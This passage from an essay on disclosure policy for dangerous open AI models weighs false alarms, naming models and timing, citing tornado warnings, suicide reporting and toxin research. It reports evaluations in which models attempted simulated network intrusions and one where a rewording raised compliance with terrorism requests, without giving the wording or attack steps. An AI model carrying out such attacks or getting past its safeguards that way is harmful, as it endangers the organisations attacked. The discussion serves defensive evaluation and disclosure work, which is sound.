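Tornado warnings provide better evidence, because forecasters issue thousands of them and can check whether a tornado followed. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter examined tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

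False alarms may lead people to stop taking shelter, but casualty figures don't show what people did. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States by Lim, Liu and Egnoto, found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio didn't predict whether residents took protective action. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour, while Simmons and Sutter relied on differences in casualties between areas, which may have had other causes. False alarms may therefore do harm, but the size of the effect is uncertain even for tornadoes.

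For an open model, false alarms would make later warnings less useful to defenders. Suppose that a true warning would cut attackers' success rate by 20% if all defenders took it seriously, but half of them ignore it because of earlier false alarms. If the gain also halves, to 10%, the largest newcomer share at which the warning still reduces harm falls from 25% to about 11%. A warning that attracts a share between those two figures would then increase harm instead of reducing it.

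A false alarm may attract fewer successful attackers than a true warning, because people who try the model will find that it doesn't help them much. Most of the harm falls on defenders, through wasted work and lost trust. Unlike with a false tornado warning, they may also never learn that the alarm was false, because if no attack follows, either the warning was wrong or the defences worked. A claim about how many test attacks a model completed is easier to check than a prediction that criminals will use it.

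### Who has to be told?

In *Tarasoff*, the therapists had told the police, who could act. Justice Mosk, who agreed with only part of the majority's opinion, doubted that the law should require more than that. The majority thought the law could require more, because the therapists knew that Poddar was free and still dangerous. Similarly, Mindgard's report to Moonshot AI did little to protect anyone from the copies of the model already in circulation.

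The most defensible duty is to tell someone who can reduce the danger, and to tell someone else if that person does nothing. This duty is strongest for the developer, which created the risk and probably knows the model best. A site hosting the model should act on its own copies and pass serious reports to defenders. An outside researcher has a moral duty more than a legal one, and can usually satisfy it by sending the finding to a CERT, a government institute or a biosecurity organisation. One researcher can't reasonably be expected to contact the maintainers of hundreds of programs.

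A duty to tell the public usually arises only once the defenders whom the warner can contact have had a chance to prepare. It then depends on whether other people could use the warning, and whether it would help them more than it would help new attackers. If attackers are already using the model widely and the public can do something about it, there is little reason to wait. If only a few companies can act, as with the redesigned toxins that got past DNA screening, the public may not need a warning before they do. It should still get an account afterwards, so that outsiders can judge whether those companies fixed the problem.

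## What should a public warning say, and when?

Someone who decides to warn the public about a dangerous open model still has to choose how much to say. A warning could give only the type of threat, or also the ability that testers found, the model's name, the method of attack, and where to get a copy. Each added detail gives attackers more information but also helps some defenders.

| Detail | Defenders who need it | Attackers who gain from it |
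|---|---|---|
| Type of threat | Anyone deciding how much to spend on protection | People who hadn't thought of using AI for it |
| Ability that testers found | Security teams deciding what to fix first | Attackers who doubted that a free model could do it |
| Model's name | Hosts, organisations that run the model, other evaluators | People who could use the model but wouldn't have picked it out |
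| Method | Maintainers of the software under threat, evaluators repeating the test | People who have the model but lack the skill |
| Location of copies | Hosts | People who know the name but can't find a copy |

Most defenders don't need to know the model's name. A hospital installs the same security updates whichever model an attacker uses. The defenders who do need the name are mostly hosts and evaluators, and whoever issues the warning can usually contact them privately. For an obscure model, it therefore makes sense to send them the name and leave it out of the public warning.

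The order in the table is only approximate. Lewis and colleagues compare dangerous knowledge to a puzzle in which the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to publish. Everyone already knows the name of a famous model, so the hard piece is the method. If the model is an obscure altered copy, the hard piece may be its name, which also lets anyone find the copy with a search engine.

Other details in a warning can also reveal the model's name. An exact score on a public test may identify the model, and "the most capable open model" identifies it to anyone who follows the field. A writer who wants to withhold the name should check whether an outsider could work it out from the rest of the warning.

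It is safer to start with too little detail, because a warner can add more later but can't take any back.

### Evidence from reports of suicide

The best evidence that detail matters comes from reporting on suicide, where researchers have counted deaths, not just attention. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined studies that compared deaths before and after media reports. In 14 studies of celebrity suicides, total suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%) in the weeks after the reports, typically about four. In 11 studies where the media reported the celebrity's method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%).

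University of Bristol researchers wrote an editorial on the findings, and the university describes the concern as making a method "cognitively available". This is close to Bostrom's attention hazard, since the method usually isn't a secret.

The difference between 13% and 30% doesn't measure the effect of naming the method, because the 13% covers all suicides and the 30% covers only those by the celebrity's method. Suppose that 20 of every 100 suicides were by that method. A 13% rise in the total would be 13 more deaths, and a 30% rise in deaths by that method would account for 6 of them. Two or three of those 6 would have happened even if deaths by every method had risen equally. Some people may also have died by the celebrity's method instead of another one.

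Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues didn't compare reports that named the method with similar reports that left it out, so they didn't measure the effect of detail. They also excluded studies of newly emerging methods that had accounted for under 5% of suicides before the coverage, so the 30% figure mostly describes publicity for methods that people already knew about. The excluded studies would be the closest parallel to a warning about an obscure model. The results varied a lot between studies, and there were signs that studies finding no effect were less likely to be published.

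They found no clear effect from general reporting about suicide. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise in suicides, with a confidence interval from a 0.3% fall to a 0.8% rise. This is mildly reassuring about warnings that mention only a type of threat. But the estimate comes from five studies, which typically followed deaths for only a day after the coverage, and some of the articles probably helped people.

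Many countries have guidelines under which journalists should leave out the method when they report a suicide. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies from 11 countries. After the guidelines came out, the share of reports that omitted the method was about a third higher than before (range 15% to 53% higher). Only three studies looked at deaths, and their combined estimate was a 3% fall in suicides, though the data fit anything from a 16% fall to an 11% rise. Guidelines can probably get journalists to leave out details, but it is still unknown whether this saves lives.

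The guidelines also ask journalists to say where readers can get help. Scotti Requena and colleagues cite studies that linked stories about people who coped with a crisis to fewer suicides. The equivalent in a warning about an AI model is a step that defenders can take. A warning that omits this may give attackers useful information without helping defenders respond.

### The toxin that wasn't new

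Withholding details can also make a false alarm last longer. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, which they called type H. They wrote that its genetic sequence differed substantially from those of the seven known types and that no existing antitoxin worked against it. They asked to publish without the sequence, in case someone used it to make the toxin, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin existed.

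Other laboratories later received samples of the bacterium that produces the toxin, and their results contradicted both claims. A paper published in 2016 reported that the toxin was a hybrid resembling two of the known types and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. The journal's reason for secrecy was therefore mistaken, and the secrecy had limited who could find the mistake.

Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. They think at least limited disclosure might have been better in this case, because the worst outcome was a new terrorist weapon, not a global catastrophe. States with weapons programmes had struggled to spread even very lethal toxins over large areas. It is hard to say how much delay the secrecy caused, because nobody knows how soon an outsider would have noticed the mistake in a public database, and the antitoxin test also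 required samples.

If an evaluator announces that an open model has a dangerous ability but keeps the test secret, outsiders can't find out whether the test was faulty. The warning should therefore state whether an independent evaluator got the same result.

### What official evaluations disclose

The US and UK institutes name the open models in their published evaluations. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month Moonshot AI released it, and reported that it was the most capable model from a Chinese developer. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it was about eight months behind the best models. AISI also tested open models released in 2025 but kept those results internal. Its July 2026 comparison named DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

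CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open model at its release. It reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused in ten tasks that involved developing a working attack. CAISI withheld its 30 malicious requests and its biology questions, which avoids giving attackers a list of useful questions but also prevents other evaluators from repeating those tests.

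A footnote in the report also links to the model's download page, as the source of a setting used in the mathematics tests. The link hardly matters when the model is famous, but in a report on an obscure altered copy, such a link could be the most useful line for an attacker.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model a starting point inside a simulated company network and told it to attack, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. It completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

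News outlets emphasized different parts of these results. The Decoder's headline, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, stressed the model's weakness, while TechInformed led with the simulated attack the model had completed. Both are accurate, but a hospital manager who read only the first headline might relax. Whoever issues a warning can't control the headlines, but can put the finding defenders most need at the top.

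For most defenders, the useful finding is which systems the model can attack. The institutes wrote that Kimi K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone gave it access and told it to. A small company can recognise itself in that description and install its updates. Learning that Kimi K3 is better than GLM-5.2 wouldn't change what the company has to do. Rankings help governments see how quickly open models are catching up, but governments could get them privately.

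Neither the GLM-5.2 report nor the Kimi K3 assessment includes steps for defenders to take. AISI's July comparison did better by repeating official UK advice to invest in basic security and AI-based defences. The institutes' reports have mostly been measurements for people who follow AI, so security teams have to work out the practical advice themselves.

### Withheld names and citations

The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism was more selective in July 2026, when it reported how 27 models had responded to requests for help with terrorism. It named the models that had performed most safely but not the two whose safeguards had been removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. A school can use the published names to choose a model, while attackers learn only which models to avoid.

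However, Tech Against Terrorism also reported which kinds of harmful request the models refused least often, and described a change of wording that raised compliance from 17% to 42%. An attacker could try that wording on any model, so withholding two names gave less protection than it might seem. Developers needed to know the wording to fix the weakness, but Tech Against Terrorism could have told them in confidence.

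In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turn photographs of people into fake nudes. His office removed the sites' names from the public version of the complaint, but said that people had visited them over 200 million times in six months. The public learned how large the problem was without getting a list of sites to try. A school that wanted to block the sites would have needed their names, but the city could share those names privately with schools or companies that make web filters.

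The biologist Kevin Esvelt left out a smaller detail, the citations, when he warned about dangerous information on viruses. In 2017, researchers had built the horsepox virus, a harmless relative of smallpox, from pieces of synthetic DNA. Experts already knew this was possible, but news articles explained the implications to everyone else. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, warned that anyone could find dangerous information about viruses online, then pointed out the "deliberate absence of citations" in that paragraph. He argued that one more link to public information may seem nearly harmless, but many such links together make dangerous details easy for everyone to find.

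Esvelt did cite the horsepox paper, although he called its publication an example of an information hazard. His readers needed it to judge his argument, and after so much news coverage one more citation probably added little. In the paragraph without citations, he still mentioned a website that summarises such information, so leaving the citations out gave attackers some extra searching at most. It also meant that readers had to take his word for the claim or check it themselves.

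| Warning | What it disclosed | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Name, scores, safeguard results, download page | Questions used to test misuse |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Name, scores, safeguard results | Working attacks |
| Tech Against Terrorism on 27 models | Safest models, weak areas, a wording that raised compliance | Names of two models without safeguards |
| San Francisco's lawsuit | Type of service, number of sites, total visits | Names of the sites |
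| Esvelt on viruses | Type of information, one website | Citations |

Nobody seems to have published figures on how much attention models received before and after any of these warnings. AISI is well placed to do so because it knows which open models it tested privately in 2025. It could use the spike test described earlier to compare their downloads with those of the models it named in 2026, though CAISI's publicity for some of the same models would complicate the result.

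### When to publish

A warning about a type of threat can go out before any open model poses it. Open models lag behind closed ones, so defenders probably have a few months between the first closed model with a dangerous new ability and the first open one. A warning during that period attracts fewer attackers because they don't yet have an open model to use.

In 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and international warnings followed in the spring. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. AISI cautions that the gap may change, so nobody should count on having that long again.

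An assessment can also come out between a model's launch and the release of its weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot began offering the model as a service and four days before it was due to release the weights. Four days is very little time for defenders to prepare. But before the weights are out, the developer can still delay or cancel the release, so an evaluator with an alarming result should contact the developer first. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, 22 days after that model's weights came out, but it includes a stock market value from 17 July, so the published version must have appeared at least a month after the release.

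Once a model's weights are out, the best default is to notify defenders privately and tell them a fixed date when the warning will be made public. Without a date, defenders can put off their preparations and the warner can put off deciding whether to publish, while everyone who wasn't notified remains unprotected. Security teams have long used such deadlines for software flaws. CERT/CC has traditionally published flaws 45 days after first contacting the software's maker, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws, has given makers 90 days to release a patch.

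These deadlines give one company time to write a patch, so they don't carry over directly to AI models. DNA companies needed much longer to improve their screening, while a host can delete a file in an afternoon. The right delay also depends on how easily someone else could discover the danger. To use invented rates, if there is a 10% chance each week that another evaluator will find it, the chance that nobody has found it after 90 days is about 25%. If the weekly chance is only 1%, because few people have heard of the model, it is about 88%. Attackers can run similar tests and won't announce what they find, so the delay should be shorter for a popular model than for an obscure one.

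On the agreed date, the warner should publish what happened and what people can do, but doesn't have to publish everything. Software maintainers may have patched the flaws by then, but the model will be as capable as before. Naming the model may still attract new attackers, so the warner needs a separate reason to name it.

Three events can justify publishing before the agreed date:

- **Attackers are already using the model.** Their potential victims need to know how to protect themselves at once. If only one group is using it, other attackers may not know about it yet, so the warner should publish the protective steps and withhold the name.
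- **The private warning leaks.** The defenders who weren't on the list may now know less than the attackers. The warner should add protective steps to what has leaked, but doesn't have to confirm the rest. An official confirmation could convince attackers who had dismissed a rumour.
- **The defenders can't be reached privately.** If the people at risk are thousands of small clinics and schools, waiting mostly delays their protection. A general warning can go out immediately while the warner contacts hosts and software maintainers.

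Institutions that find the same danger should coordinate their announcements. The two institutes published jointly on Kimi K3, creating one news event instead of two. They updated the same page in August, which probably drew less attention than a second announcement would have.

### One warning at three levels of detail

Suppose that a government institute finds that an open model is good at breaking into company networks. This is an invented example, and so are its numbers. The institute could publish a general warning:

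> AI models that anyone can download can now help people break into computer networks. Organisations that have not installed recent security updates are most at risk. Install all updates this week, starting with systems connected directly to the internet. Turn on two-step login for remote access, and check that you can restore your data from a backup.

It could add the results of its tests:

> We tested one of these models on a copy of a small company's network. Starting from one computer inside the network, it took control of the whole network in 9 of 20 attempts. After we installed all available updates, it failed in all 20 attempts. Nobody was monitoring the network for attacks in either test. A second laboratory repeated both tests and got similar results.

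It could also name the model:

> The model is [name], which [developer] released on [date]. Sites that host the model should remove altered copies that uploaders advertise for breaking into computer systems. Organisations that run the model themselves should limit which of their systems it can access. Evaluators can ask [a CERT] for the test materials.

None of these versions says which flaws the model exploited, what instructions the testers gave it or where to find a copy.

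The general warning suits an obscure model, because small organisations can follow its advice without knowing which model is dangerous. It also suits a threat that so far comes only from closed models, if the institute changes its first sentence. But people may ignore the warning, because it resembles a lot of other security advice and they can't check the claim behind it.

The test results give organisations a better reason to act, because they show that updates stopped the attack. Publishing them makes sense when the hosts and software maintainers have had time to prepare but many other organisations still haven't installed the updates. However, attackers also learn from them that a free model can now carry out such an attack. If hundreds of models could have produced the result, attackers still have to find a suitable one. But publishing the result practically names the model if only two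 or three could have produced it, so the institute should then make the decision as if it were naming the model.

The warning that names the model suits one that is already famous or that many attackers already use, such as GLM-5.3, because the name then draws few new attackers to count under the break-even rule. For a little-known altered copy, the institute can send the named warning to hosts and publish only the general one.

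If the danger were biological, updates and backups would not help, and most readers could not act on any of the three versions. In that case, the institute should warn DNA companies first and publish a general account later, as happened with the redesigned toxins.
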